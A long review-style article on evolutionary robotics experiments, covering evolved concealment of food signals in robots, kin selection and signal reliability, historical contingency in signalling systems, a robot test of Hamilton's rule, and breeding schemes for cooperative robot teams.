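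Animals may also find it harder to suppress a cue than a robot does to switch off a lamp. A small rodent crossing the forest floor at night always makes some noise that an owl might hear. It can only evolve to move more quietly or to avoid the noisiest ground.

### Hiding and misleading

Some press coverage described the result as lying. Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* reported that the robots had evolved to deceive each other about the food. Yong's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (2009) also called the behavior deception, although most of the article describes robots concealing information.

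If robots benefited from luring competitors away from the food, selection should have raised the rate at which they lit up elsewhere above its random starting level of one half. The 2009 paper describes a general decrease in lighting that was greatest at the food, which fits hiding better. Mitri's summary in the thesis describes selection as reducing light at the food and favouring signals in other areas, which is more compatible with luring.

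The robots' responses also suggest that the remaining light still pointed weakly towards the food. The populations were significantly attracted to blue light in every generation from 36 to 500, and the robots with the highest average score were slightly attracted to it, with a response of 0.09. If the light had misled its followers on average, the best response should have been to avoid it. Mild attraction gave only a slight advantage, however, as robots with responses from −0.29 to 0.37 did not score significantly worse than the best ones. As in the 2007 runs, some of the attraction could also be left over from earlier generations. Overall, the data are better evidence that the robots suppressed information than that they lied.

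Philosophers and biologists draw the line between withholding information and deception in different places. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, a paper on what signals mean in game theory, treats withholding information as "quite distinct from deception". By this paper's definition, deception requires a message with false content that leads the receiver to act in a way that harms itself and benefits the sender. In the paper's example, low-quality males sometimes send a costly signal that high-quality males always send. A female that accepts such a male gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 1 she would have got by refusing. By this standard, a robot that turns its lamp off at the food is withholding information. A robot that lights its lamp far from the food could deceive another in a particular encounter if the follower lost time and the sender gained by it, but the Lausanne researchers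 did not measure individual encounters.

For their simulation in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) define dishonesty as using a light when not on food, and information suppression as not using it when on food. Applying these definitions requires only a record of the lamps. The Lausanne robots did both, but so did the first generation, before the lamps had evolved any function. Blythe and Scott-Phillips avoid labeling such early behavior dishonesty or suppression by using the two terms only once a communication system exists. Before that, they call a light away from food merely unreliable.

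In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) make the best case for calling concealment deceptive. They argue that a trait is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, which includes making the true state of the world appear less probable. The trait need not involve a signal, benefit the deceiver or harm the target. As long as some robots still light up at the food, a dark part of the arena is slightly less likely to contain it. A robot that feeds with its lamp off therefore makes the light a worse guide to where the food is, and this behavior spread because it had that effect. On this account, hiding the food is arguably a form of deception, even if no robot was ever lured away.

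One later result is hard to explain by concealment alone. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) compared unrelated robots that could see blue light with robots that could emit it but not see it. The lamps of the robots that could see blue light were less reliable guides to the food, as expected if selection favoured hiding the food, but these robots also scored lower. The researchers attribute both differences to the loss of accidental information. This explains the lower reliability but not the lower score, because the robots that could not see blue light could never have used that information.

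Either misleading lights or mutation could have caused the loss. Eight weights connect the blue-light inputs to the tracks, and at a mutation rate of one per cent per bit, about 47 per cent of new genomes have a mutation in at least one of them. These mutations have no effect on a blind robot, but they can disrupt a sighted robot's steering whenever a lamp comes into view, wherever the lamp is. This would fit Mitri's earlier finding that the robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, in either direction, had the lowest scores.

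## How kinship and chance shape the signals that evolve

The robots that hid their food were unrelated and competed as individuals, while those that signalled its location were clones or had been selected as groups. Most animal families fall between strangers and clones in relatedness. To see what evolves in between, Mitri and colleagues bred robots at five levels of relatedness, in the same experiment that compared unrelated robots that could and could not see blue light. A year later, members of the group bred 20 populations of clones under identical conditions and obtained two different signalling systems.

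### Five levels of relatedness

The groups now had eight robots instead of ten, with room for six of them at the food. Selection always acted on individuals, and the best 160 of 800 robots supplied the next generation. Each of the five levels of relatedness had 30 replicates, so 150 populations evolved for 500 generations.

The levels of relatedness were 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1. For 0.54, the software grouped six copies of one genome with two unrelated robots, and for 0.75 it grouped seven copies with one unrelated robot. Real families are not made up like this, but the researchers argue that only the average relatedness should matter, because a robot can't distinguish its clones from strangers and so can't signal only to its clones.

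The researchers measured reliability with the information index from their 2009 study, but left out the moments when a robot saw no blue light. Dark lamps therefore no longer lower the value. As before, light that consistently marks the poison also counts as reliable.

Reliability rose with relatedness across the populations. The correlation was 0.58, so relatedness accounted for only about a third of the variation in reliability. More closely related robots lit their lamps more often at the food and less often at the poison and elsewhere. Populations with more reliable light also found food better, with a correlation of 0.84 between reliability and score. Scores increased with relatedness up to 0.75, the level in groups of seven clones and one unrelated robot, but groups of pure clones did no better.

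The higher scores of related groups depended on robots seeing one another's lamps. When the researchers tested robots that could light their lamps but could not see blue, relatedness had no significant effect on the score (correlation 0.12).

Kin selection predicts this trend. The researchers did not measure how much a robot lost by lighting its lamp or how much the others gained, so the experiment does not show the point at which revealing food becomes advantageous.

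### Frequent signals and honest signals

Biologists can rarely record what an animal perceives, so they often count signals and treat the count as a measure of honesty. But greater honesty can mean either more signalling or less. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives, and researchers have taken both as evidence that kinship makes signals more reliable. Begging less is cooperative because it leaves more food for nestmates, whereas calling more is cooperative because alarm calls mainly help others.

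Counting the robots' signals can be misleading even when the signal and the task stay the same. How often they lit up overall had no significant correlation with relatedness (0.10), because related robots used their lamps more at the food but less elsewhere. Populations that signalled more scored lower when the robots were unrelated (a correlation of −0.49) and higher when they were clones (0.88), with no significant relationship at the three levels of relatedness in between.

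Part of this reversal probably comes from where the robots spent their time. Suppose unrelated robots have their lamps on for 10 per cent of their time at the food and 60 per cent of their time elsewhere. If they spend half the trial at the food, their lamps are on for 35 per cent of the trial. If they forage badly and spend only 30 per cent of the trial there, their lamps are on for 45 per cent. Suppose clones instead have their lamps on for 90 per cent of their time at the food and 10 per cent elsewhere. The same drop in foraging reduces their signalling from 50 to 34 per cent of the trial. More signalling can therefore accompany worse foraging in one population and better foraging in another, even if no robot responds to the light.

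The clones' strong correlation may also reflect the two signalling systems that evolved in 2007. Food signals last longer than poison signals and led to higher scores, so the populations that signalled often would mostly be those that signalled food.

Robots lost no points for producing light in these runs, which might have allowed useless signals to persist. The researchers therefore did more runs in which a robot lost 0.04 points for every time step its lamp was on. A robot that kept its lamp on for a whole trial lost 48 points, as much as it could gain in 2.4 seconds of feeding. The table shows how the two measures correlate with the populations' scores in runs with and without this penalty. The scores exclude the penalty, so they reflect only foraging.

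| Relatedness | Frequency, free light | Reliability, free light | Frequency, costly light | Reliability, costly light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49 | Not significant (−0.20) | −0.37 | Above 0.41 |
| 0.25 | Not significant | Above 0.60 | −0.45 | Not significant (−0.35) |
| 0.54 | Not significant | Above 0.60 | Above 0.69 | Above 0.41 |
| 0.75 | Not significant | Above 0.60 | Above 0.69 | Above 0.41 |
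| 1 | 0.88 | Above 0.60 | Above 0.69 | Above 0.41 |

Even this small penalty for using light made frequency a much better predictor of scores among the more closely related robots, perhaps because they now tended to keep their lamps off where light didn't help. The reliability index was a significantly better predictor than frequency only at a relatedness of 0. The researchers conclude that higher index values went with higher scores whether or not light carried a penalty. That is mostly right, but at a relatedness of 0.25 with the penalty, the correlation was negative and narrowly missed significance.

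Single values in the table may also be unreliable. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 20 replicates, Mitri found a significant negative correlation of −0.53 between frequency and score at a relatedness of 0.54. That correlation disappeared in the version with 30 replicates, but the contrast between strangers and clones was nearly identical in both.

Mitri addresses this problem by measuring reliability from the receiver's side. This is easy in a robot, because the experimenter can read its camera input directly, but much harder in an animal. The problem might never have appeared in a simpler model without an arena, crowds or limited vision, where counting signals could have been enough.

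### The same question in bacteria

Mitri, Wischmann and colleagues reviewed robot models of social behaviour and complained that biologists had tested hardly any of the resulting hypotheses in living organisms. The link between kinship and honest signals is a partial exception, because bacteria breed fast enough for a comparable experiment. Many bacteria release small signal molecules and respond to their concentration, a process called quorum sensing. When the molecules are plentiful, the cells produce enzymes that release nutrients from their surroundings. Each cell uses its own resources to make signals and enzymes, but its neighbours share the nutrients.

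Theory gives a further reason not to equate the amount of signalling with honesty here. *Collective sensing and collective responses in quorum-sensing bacteria* describes a model by Brown and Johnstone in which clones need only a "conspiratorial whisper", a low and constant level of signal that keeps their shared costs down. Signalling is highest when strains are partly mixed and cells' interests partly conflict, because a cell can then gain by inducing its neighbours to produce more of the shared enzymes. It falls again when relatedness is very low.

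In *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015) looked for this rise and fall in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They divided each population among ten tubes, starting every tube from one colony for high relatedness, two for intermediate or ten for low. After a day's growth they pooled the tubes and picked new founders, so tubes that had grown well contributed more. They ran 20 rounds, or about 120 bacterial generations, with five populations per treatment.

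The bacteria evolved to signal less and produce less enzyme than their ancestor at low relatedness, and to do more of both at high relatedness. This agrees with the robot experiment on the main point, that communication about a shared benefit deteriorates as relatedness falls.

The predicted peak at intermediate relatedness did not appear. Coercion could have benefited the cells that used it, since a mutant that neither signalled nor responded had an advantage over normal cells, and this advantage grew when the researchers added synthetic signal that stimulated the normal cells. But in this species, taking up signal also makes a cell produce more of it, so a mutation that weakens a cell's response tends to weaken its signalling too. Popat and colleagues suggest that this link prevented cells that signal strongly and respond weakly from evolving quickly. The amount of signal was therefore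 a fair guide to cooperation, for reasons specific to how these cells work.

Selection led to similar bacterial behaviour through different genetic changes. In the bacteria they sequenced, the researchers found mutations in three genes known to affect quorum sensing, all in the low-relatedness treatment and each in a different population. In robots, chance differences also affected behaviour, producing different signalling systems.

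### One colour or two

*Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations* (Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, 2012) describes 20 populations that evolved for 1,000 generations in the same kind of arena. Each population had 100 groups of 20 clones, so a robot had nothing to gain by hiding food from its companions. There was no poison, and the food gave off no light, so a robot could detect it only by driving onto it. Each robot could light up blue or green, but not both at once, and could see both colours. Its score was the share of the trial it spent on the food.

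All 20 populations evolved to show one colour at the food, on average for 86 per cent of the time they spent there. The researchers called this the primary colour, whichever of the two it was. In 11 populations, robots stayed mostly dark away from the food, while in the other nine they often showed the secondary colour there, in effect marking places without food. The one-signal populations scored higher on average, at 0.196 against 0.168.

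The two groups began to diverge within ten generations. In the one-signal populations, the primary colour at the food soon became more common than the secondary colour elsewhere, which had almost vanished by generation 50. In the two-signal populations, the secondary colour increased first and the food signal developed more slowly.

The robots' wiring suggests that the initial difference between the two systems could have been as small as the sign of a single weight, leaving aside the influence of what the robot sees. One input has its highest value when the robot is on the food and its lowest when it is off it, presumably 1 and −1. A positive weight from this input to a colour tends to turn that colour on at the food, and a negative weight tends to turn it on everywhere else. If both colours have positive weights, the robot shows the stronger one at the food and stays dark elsewhere. If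 one weight is positive and the other negative, it shows one colour at the food and the other away from it.

A small difference can then grow because signals and responses reinforce each other, as they did in 2007. If many robots happen to show green away from the food, robots evolve to avoid green, and a group then benefits from keeping its green lamps on. If blue at the food becomes common first, robots evolve to use blue, so green adds little and mutations that switch it off do no harm.

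To test which signals mattered, Wischmann and colleagues prevented the robots from showing one colour, either at the food or away from it, and measured the scores again. They did this in every generation of every population. Blocking the primary colour at the food lowered the scores of both one-signal and two-signal populations. Blocking the secondary colour away from the food lowered the scores of two-signal populations in every generation after the first, but never had a significant effect in one-signal populations.

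This is strong evidence that the second colour was a working signal rather than a leftover. Its early effect also complicates the researchers' explanation, which emphasises the order in which mutations and recombinations arose and spread. Only one round of breeding had taken place by the second generation, and each population had started from its own random genomes, so the makeup of the first generation may have influenced the outcome as much as the order of later mutations did. Either way, the cause was chance, since the environment and the rules of selection were the same for every population.

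*Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation in animal communication* argues that different ancestors and random events such as mutation put species on increasingly divergent paths, even under similar selection. This is hard to establish for animals, because when two related species signal differently, the cause might always be an unnoticed difference between their past or present habitats.

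### The reversal in mixed groups

At generation 1,000, Wischmann and colleagues put ten robots from one population into the arena with ten from another. They tested every pair of populations this way, with many different groups from each. The robots did not evolve any further, and none had ever been selected for dealing with robots from other populations.

Both kinds of robot scored lower when they were mixed together, but the one-signal robots lost 43.6 per cent of their score and the two-signal robots only 16.1 per cent. The two-signal populations, which had previously scored lower, now averaged 0.14, compared with 0.111 for the one-signal populations. These averages cover all opponents, including others of the same kind, so they do not measure a direct contest between the two systems.

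The researchers describe a trade-off between efficiency and robustness, but do not show why using two signals was more robust. The reason may be that the colours had no fixed meaning. A robot that follows blue to food may meet outsiders that show blue only away from food, or that show green while feeding, a signal it has not evolved to follow. Robots with two signals might cope better because they can use one when the other fails. Repeating the blocking tests in the mixed groups would show whether the second colour was responsible.

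### Why the weaker system persists

One signal worked better than two in unmixed groups, but no two-signal population dropped its second colour. According to *Deciphering communication* (2012), a summary from the Lausanne institute, to drop it a population would have to change how it sends information and how it responds at the same time.

The 2007 experiment shows the difficulty most clearly. Clones that signalled poison and avoided blue light did worse than clones that signalled food and approached blue light, but switching to the better strategy takes two changes, each harmful without the other. If a mutation only makes poison signallers light their lamps at the food instead, they still avoid blue light, so each robot that finds food drives the others away from it. If a mutation only changes their response, they approach blue light while their companions are still showing it at the poison.

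Biologists often picture this as a landscape, an image the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each combination of signalling and response is a point, and its height is its score. The two working systems are peaks, and the mismatched combinations form a valley between them. Selection favours steps uphill, so a population on the lower peak tends to stay there.

A large enough mutation could cross the valley in one step, but it would be rare. At the mutation rate of the 2007 experiment, with 100 new genomes per generation, two particular bits would change in the same genome about once in 100 generations, and three about once in 10,000. Changing one bit can reverse a weight, but the response to blue light depends on eight weights, so turning avoidance into attraction while also moving the signal probably takes more than two changes. None of these populations switched in the last 200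 generations, which fits this estimate. Switches might well occur in a much larger population or over a much longer time.

Floreano and colleagues inferred that the valley existed from this stability and from the need for signals and responses to match. In the 2012 experiment, the blocking tests measured the initial drop into the valley. Switching off the second colour in a two-signal population immediately lowered its score, so a mutation with the same effect would be at a disadvantage, even though populations that had never relied on that colour did better.

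The more a population would lose by abandoning its present system, the more firmly it should be stuck with it. The clones selected as groups in 2007 had their lamps on for most of their time at the poison, and none of them switched. In the two other treatments where poison signals evolved, the robots gave them far less often. Such a rare signal cannot help much, so a population loses little by drifting away from it and can then evolve the better food signal. All four switches to food signals occurred in these two treatments, three among clones selected as individuals and one among unrelated robots selected as groups.

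## Robots that share food with relatives: the test of Hamilton's rule

The signalling experiments broadly fit the theory of kin selection, since unrelated robots hid their food and clones revealed it. But the experiments could not test Hamilton's rule quantitatively, because nobody knew how many points a robot lost by lighting its lamp or how many the others gained. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, studied a simpler kind of help, with a cost and a benefit they could set. A robot that had collected food could keep the reward or give it to the rest of its group. If the rule is right, sharing should spread only once relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit (r > c/b).

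### Keeping or sharing

The robots were simulated versions of the Alice, a two-wheeled machine 2 cm square and 4 cm tall. Eight of them moved around an arena 50 cm across that held eight food items. To collect an item, a robot had to find it, line up with it and push it to the one white wall. Four infrared sensors detected nearby objects. One sat higher than the rest, which let the robot tell food from other robots. Two vision sensors located the white wall.

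These six sensors and a constant input led to three hidden neurons, and the hidden neurons led to three outputs. Two outputs drove the wheels. The third determined who got the reward for a delivered item. If the robot kept it, it gained c points. If it shared, it gained nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally. A robot's fitness was therefore

fitness = c × (items it kept) + (b/7) × (items the other seven shared).

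The robots did not hand anything over in the arena. The software simply credited the points.

Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups, and each group foraged in ten one-minute trials. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its own fitness, so selection always acted on individuals. Competition between relatives can cancel the advantage of helping, but there was little of it here because each robot competed against the whole population, rather than its own group, to leave descendants.

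The levels of relatedness were the same as in the 2010 signalling experiment (0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1), and the experimenters again set them by mixing clones and strangers. Take a group with six copies of one genome and two unrelated robots. Each of the six has five clones among its seven companions, and the other two have none, so the average chance that a companion is a clone is

r = (6 × 5/7 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 30/56 ≈ 0.54.

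Strictly, r also requires subtracting the small chance that a random member of the population is a clone, which lowers 0.75 to 0.7492.

Suppose that keeping an item is worth 1 point to a robot and sharing it is worth 4 points to the others, so c/b is 0.25. In groups with r = 0.54, sharing an item gives the sharer's clones just over 2 points on average, more than the 1 point the sharer gives up. In groups with r = 0.25, the clones get exactly 1 point on average, so there is no net gain or loss. In groups of unrelated robots, the sharer has no clones to benefit.

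As in the signalling experiment, a robot could not direct its help towards its clones. All the robots looked alike, they started from random positions, and their networks had no memory of past encounters.

Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, giving 25 treatments. The lowest ratio was 0.01, and the other four matched the four positive levels of relatedness. Selection on sharing should therefore have been neutral in the four treatments where the ratio equaled relatedness. They avoided a ratio of zero because food a robot kept would then have been worth nothing, and selection would not have favored foraging among unrelated robots. In each treatment, 20 populations evolved for 500 generations. Running the trials with physical robots in a single arena would have taken about 950 years.

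### On either side of the threshold

The robots began with random weights and shared about half of the items they delivered. Foraging improved quickly in the following generations. The robots came to share most of their food in treatments where r was greater than c/b, and to keep nearly all of it where r was smaller.

The contrast was greatest at the lowest ratio, where an item was worth a hundred times more to the others than to the robot that had collected it. Sharing reached a very high level whenever the robots were at all related, but almost disappeared among unrelated robots. While the others were still sharing half of their items, a robot that kept everything would have raised its score by only about one per cent. Over 500 generations, this small advantage was enough to deprive the whole population of a far larger reward.

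Where r equalled c/b, the robots still shared about half of their food on average, but the populations differed widely. Waibel and colleagues measured this variation with a standardised variance, which is 0 if all populations share equally often and 1 if each shares either everything or nothing. It was 0.204 where r equalled c/b, 0.018 where r was higher and 0.015 where r was lower. For an average of one half, 0.204 means a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. Random drift should produce such wide variation when neither sharing nor keeping food has an advantage.

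These neutral treatments test the threshold most precisely. The levels of relatedness were about 0.25 apart, so the other treatments alone would have located the threshold only roughly. If the true threshold had been somewhat higher or lower than c/b, sharing should have moved consistently in one direction when relatedness equaled c/b, and it did not. But with 20 populations and so much variation, the researchers could have missed an average shift of several percentage points.

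Sharing never reached exactly 0 or 100 per cent, because mutation kept reintroducing the less fit behaviour. Populations came closer to these extremes when r was further from c/b, as expected if selection removed those mutations more strongly there.

### Genes with tangled effects

Even with these payoffs, the rule could have failed. Hamilton's original derivation assumed weak selection, and biologists usually apply the rule on the assumption that genes don't interact and don't affect several traits at once. The robots had no separate gene for altruism. Of their 33 weights, 21 led into the hidden neurons that influenced both the wheels and the sharing output, so one mutation could change both how a robot steered and what it did with its food. A population might then fail to evolve sharing because the mutations that favoured it also made the robots worse at foraging.

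To test how intertwined the genes' effects were, Waibel and colleagues took 4,000 robots from the final generation in each of two treatments. Robots in one treatment mostly kept their food (r = 0.25, c/b = 0.75), while those in the other mostly shared it (r = 0.75, c/b = 0.25). The researchers changed one randomly chosen weight in each robot by an eighth of its range and compared 100 trials before the change with 100 after it.

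The evidence is strongest for interactions between genes. The researchers tested whether a mutation had the same effect on performance in robots that already carried a different mutation. The effect differed significantly in 59.3 per cent of cases in the first treatment and 58.4 per cent in the second, far more than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance.

The evidence that single mutations affected both foraging and sharing is weaker. The paper reports that 1.36 per cent of the mutations that affected sharing in the first treatment, and 4.91 per cent in the second, also affected foraging, but its counts show that these are percentages of *all* the mutations tested. Of the mutations that significantly changed sharing, 39 per cent in the first treatment and 44 per cent in the second also changed foraging. But only 3.5 per cent of mutations in the first treatment significantly changed sharing,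 which chance alone could explain. The 11 per cent that did so in the second treatment are more convincing evidence.

Many mutations also had large effects. Foraging performance changed by more than a quarter in 40 per cent of the robots in the first treatment and 44 per cent in the second. Some of these changes were probably noise, since only about 15 per cent of the mutations in the second treatment altered performance significantly. Even so, the robots' genetics clearly violated the rule's usual assumptions, and the threshold for altruism still matched the rule's prediction.

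### Whether the test could have failed

Waibel and colleagues kept one of the usual assumptions, that costs and benefits are additive. Sharing an item always took c points from its owner and gave the others b points in total, however much those others shared. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the assumption often doesn't hold for animals. For example, a hunter's help may be worthless unless others join in, and a tenth guard may add little to the work of nine.

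They also argue that interactions between genes within one robot are conceptually similar to non-additive payoffs between robots. The similarity is limited, because gene interactions make it harder for a population to produce a given behaviour but don't change the behaviour's payoff once it exists. Non-additive payoffs do change it, and they are the main reason theorists expect the simple form of Hamilton's rule to fail.

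The experimenters also gave the robots an output for sharing food and decided what it did. The robots had to evolve a way of finding food and pushing it to the wall, but to share it or keep it they needed only to get that output above or below a threshold. In the lamp experiments, by contrast, a signal helped nobody until other robots had evolved a response to it. The 2011 experiment therefore tested when altruism spreads, and has little bearing on how an altruistic behaviour first arises.

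The biologist Martin Nowak, a critic of Hamilton's rule, objected that the study "tells us nothing" about whether the rule makes correct predictions for real organisms, as MIT Technology Review reported. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, because the researchers chose the values of b and c, which are the main uncertainty in nature. But choosing them also allowed the researchers to compare 25 combinations of cost, benefit and relatedness, which no field biologist could do.

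A field study of long-tailed tits, small birds that sometimes help feed the chicks of other pairs, shows the difference. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* estimates that helping lowers a bird's chance of surviving by 0.23, and converts this into a loss of 0.0287 "genetic equivalents", a unit that weights offspring by relatedness. The benefit is the product of four more estimates: a brood of 8.9 chicks, 53 per cent of them male, an increase of 0.062 in the chance that a chick joins the breeding population, and a relatedness, r, of 0.16 between the helper and the brood. This comes to about 0.047, more than the loss, so the rule holds for the tits. But this is a single comparison at one value of r, and an error in any of the estimates would change the result.

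### The dispute over costs and benefits

The robot study appeared during a bitter argument about Hamilton's rule. In 2010, Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that the rule "almost never holds". The following year, more than a hundred biologists signed a reply defending Hamilton's approach as being as general as the theory of natural selection.

Van Veelen (2018) explains in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that much of the disagreement comes from two definitions of cost and benefit. The rule can fail under the *counterfactual* definition, in which the cost is how much helping lowers the helper's own fitness, compared with not helping, and the benefit is how much it raises the recipient's.

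One of van Veelen's examples is a two-player game. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 3.1. A player who cooperates with a non-cooperator therefore loses 1.9 points (c) and brings the other player 1.1 (b). Since r is never greater than 1, rb is always smaller than c, and by Hamilton's rule cooperation should never spread.

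But if a few cooperators appear in a population of non-cooperators, and relatedness is high enough that three quarters of their partners also cooperate, they average 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 2.3 points, while the non-cooperators get 2. Cooperation spreads even though rb − c is negative, because the simple rule leaves out a bonus of 1.8 points that players get only when both cooperate.

The *regression* definition avoids such failures by calculating b and c from the observed numbers of offspring. The researcher fits a linear equation that relates each individual's number of offspring to its own genes for cooperation and to those of its partners. The coefficients for these two terms serve as the cost and the benefit, respectively. With b and c defined this way, rb exceeds c whenever selection has made cooperation more common, whatever the payoffs were.

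This makes the rule general but untestable. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) compares it to the observation that the winner of a US presidential election is whoever gets a majority in the electoral college. Breaking down the votes by state adds detail to the result but doesn't predict it. Birch nevertheless defends the regression version as a way to classify explanations. For example, if a trait lowers its bearer's lifetime fitness and still spreads through selection, its benefits must be going to individuals that tend to carry the same genes.

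Waibel and colleagues fixed b and c before evolution began, so they at least used the rule to predict the outcome rather than describe it afterwards. But with additive payoffs, the two definitions agree, and the counterfactual version of the rule can't fail either, except through chance or mutation. According to van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), this is the only case in which there is consensus that the classical rule works. The robот experiment's success therefore does little to settle the dispute, which is about the other cases.

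Van Veelen's later paper extends the rule to them by adding terms. With a bonus for joint cooperation, the condition becomes

r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ > c,

where b₁ is the ordinary benefit, b₂ is the bonus, r₁ is ordinary relatedness, and r₂ measures how much more often cooperators than non-cooperators receive the bonus. While cooperators are rare, r₂ is equal to r₁. In the game above, cooperation then spreads if 1.1r + 1.8r is greater than 1.9, which requires a relatedness of at least 0.66. As cooperators become common, r₂ rises towards 1 and the required relatedness falls to about 0.09. The same relatives can therefore be too distant for cooperation to get started but close enough to maintain it.

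Van Veelen concludes that biologists should find out how fitness depends on the behaviour of everyone involved, instead of asking whether Hamilton's rule holds. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on the paper, Allen (2025) agrees that a single cost and a single benefit may not be enough to describe cooperation in nature. Allen adds that the extended version, like the regression version, describes a known outcome of selection rather than predicting it.

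The experimenters knew from the start how the robots' fitness depended on their behaviour, because they had set the payoffs themselves. A more demanding test would use payoffs on which the simple and extended versions of Hamilton's rule disagree, such as a bonus for groups in which several robots share. The lamp experiments probably already had such payoffs. The first lamp at the food helps the robots that are still searching, a fifth lamp adds little, and a newcomer does more harm when the space around the food is nearly full.

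Other parts of the dispute have little to do with the robots. Nowak and Allen (2015, *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*) and Queller, Rong and Liao (2015, *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*) argued over the 2010 model of how insect colonies with sterile workers evolve. Queller and colleagues found that the model neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insights. The robot experiment has no queens, workers or growing colonies, so its results can't settle the argument.

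### How to breed a cooperative team

Relatedness is also a practical matter for engineers, who must decide when breeding a team of robots whether its members should be clones and whether to select individuals or whole teams. *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, by Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, compared the four combinations, first in a simple simulation of ants and then in the 2007 signalling experiment.

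In the simulation, teams of 20 ants searched for four small and four large food items. One ant could carry a small item and got 1 point for it. A large item needed two ants and earned every member of the team 0.8 points, including those that had not helped. Each carrier therefore got 0.2 points less than for a small item, while the other 18 ants gained 14.4 points between them. Each ant had three genes, which only influenced when it used each of three ready-made behaviours: collecting small items, asking for help with large ones, and answering such requests.

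The researchers defined altruists as ants that ignored small items and worked only on large ones. Fewer than 10 per cent of unrelated ants selected as individuals became altruists, but altruists became much more common under the other three schemes. Clone teams collected the most food, whichever level of selection the researchers used.

Unrelated ants selected as teams included many altruists, yet scored no better than the mostly selfish ants selected as individuals. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this scheme breaks up successful teams in every generation by mating their members with ants from other teams and regrouping the offspring at random.

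Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared breeding schemes using simulated Alice robots, which had to evolve the ability to push an item together. They tested teams of ten robots on three tasks, with 20 runs of 300 generations for each combination of task and breeding scheme.

| Task | Items in the arena | Who earned a point for a delivered item | Breeding scheme with the best teams |
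|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation needed | 6 small | The robot that delivered it | Unrelated robots, individual selection |
| Cooperation | 4 large | All ten robots | Clones, either level of selection |
| Costly cooperation | 6 small, 4 large | Small: the robot that delivered it; large: all ten robots | Clones, either level of selection |

Unrelated robots did best at the first task because each generation included 1,000 different genomes, compared with 100 when every team consisted of clones. The advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both kinds of team the same number of genomes and trials per genome.

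Unrelated robots selected as teams did worst even when the task involved no teamwork. The likely reason, as in the 2007 runs without lamps, is that selecting whole teams keeps poor foragers that happened to be in good teams. This inefficiency could also explain much of the low score of the unrelated ants selected as teams.

When the task required two robots to push together, the best clone teams scored up to 70 per cent higher than the best teams of unrelated robots. Part of the difference arose because every robot received the reward, so selection could not distinguish robots that had pushed from those that had not. But clones still scored higher when only the two pushers earned points and the numbers of genomes and trials were equal. The researchers suggest that a clone has to adapt to only one kind of partner, while an unrelated robot must work with nine different partners that change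 every generation.

In the third task, robots could collect small items instead of pushing large ones. Clones collected a larger proportion of the large items than of the small ones, as did unrelated robots selected as teams. Unrelated robots selected as individuals did the reverse and left most of the large items uncollected.

Waibel and colleagues then showed that changing the reward scheme alone could undermine cooperation that had already evolved. For the first 300 generations, they gave five points to each of the two robots that pushed a large item, and unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved to collect a greater proportion of large items than small ones. After that, each large item earned one point for each of the ten team members. A large item was still worth ten points to the team, but a robot could now get its share while collecting small items for itself. By generation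 500, the robots had largely switched to small items, and the average score had fallen. Some cooperation survived because the robots' simple networks could not reliably tell large items from small ones.

The paper calls pushing a large item altruistic because the pushers end up with fewer points than team-mates who collect small items. This is a looser standard than Hamilton's, which compares a robot's score with what it would have scored had it not helped. A pusher earned one point, the same as for collecting a small item. It was an altruist in Hamilton's sense only if finding and waiting for a partner took time in which it could have earned more. This is likely, but the experiment did not measure it.

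Both papers favour using clones for tasks that may require cooperation. *Evolution of Altruistic Robots* recommends selecting them as teams, which saves the engineer from working out what each robot contributed. The 2009 paper adds that the population should contain many teams, so that evolution doesn't settle too early on a mediocre solution.

This advice applies to tasks in which all robots can do the same job. Neither comparison included tasks that reward specialists, where a team of different robots might do better. Both also left out teams of intermediate relatedness, which could in principle combine the variety of strangers with the cooperation of clones. The later signalling experiment gives some support to this idea, because groups of seven clones and one stranger found food as well as groups made up only of clones.

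Floreano was more confident that the method would apply widely. He said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *Robots Evolve to Look Out for Their Own* that the 2011 experiment had yielded an algorithm for evolving cooperation "in any type of robot", and that his laboratory was already using it to help flying robots stay in formation. Formation flying is a plausible use because the robots all do the same job and an engineer can easily make them clones.

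## Restraint and self-sacrifice in populations without a set score

In the food-sharing experiment, Waibel and colleagues set how many points a robot lost by sharing and how many the others gained, and their software used the points to determine how many descendants each robot had. Evolution can also run without a score, so that a genome's success depends only on how often it gets copied. Researchers have looked for altruism in two such systems. In one, simulated robots left behind food they could have eaten. In the other, computer programs gave energy to their neighbours or destroyed themselves.

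### How a genome spreads without a score

Montanier and Bredeche (2011), in *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, used a form of embodied evolution called mEDEA (minimal environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation). One lifetime of an agent goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with one active genome, which sets the weights of its neural network, and an empty store for other genomes.
2. At every time step, it broadcasts a slightly mutated copy of its active genome over a short distance. It also stores the genomes it receives from agents nearby.
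3. After 400 steps, it deletes its active genome and picks a new one at random from its store.
4. It empties the store and begins the next lifetime.

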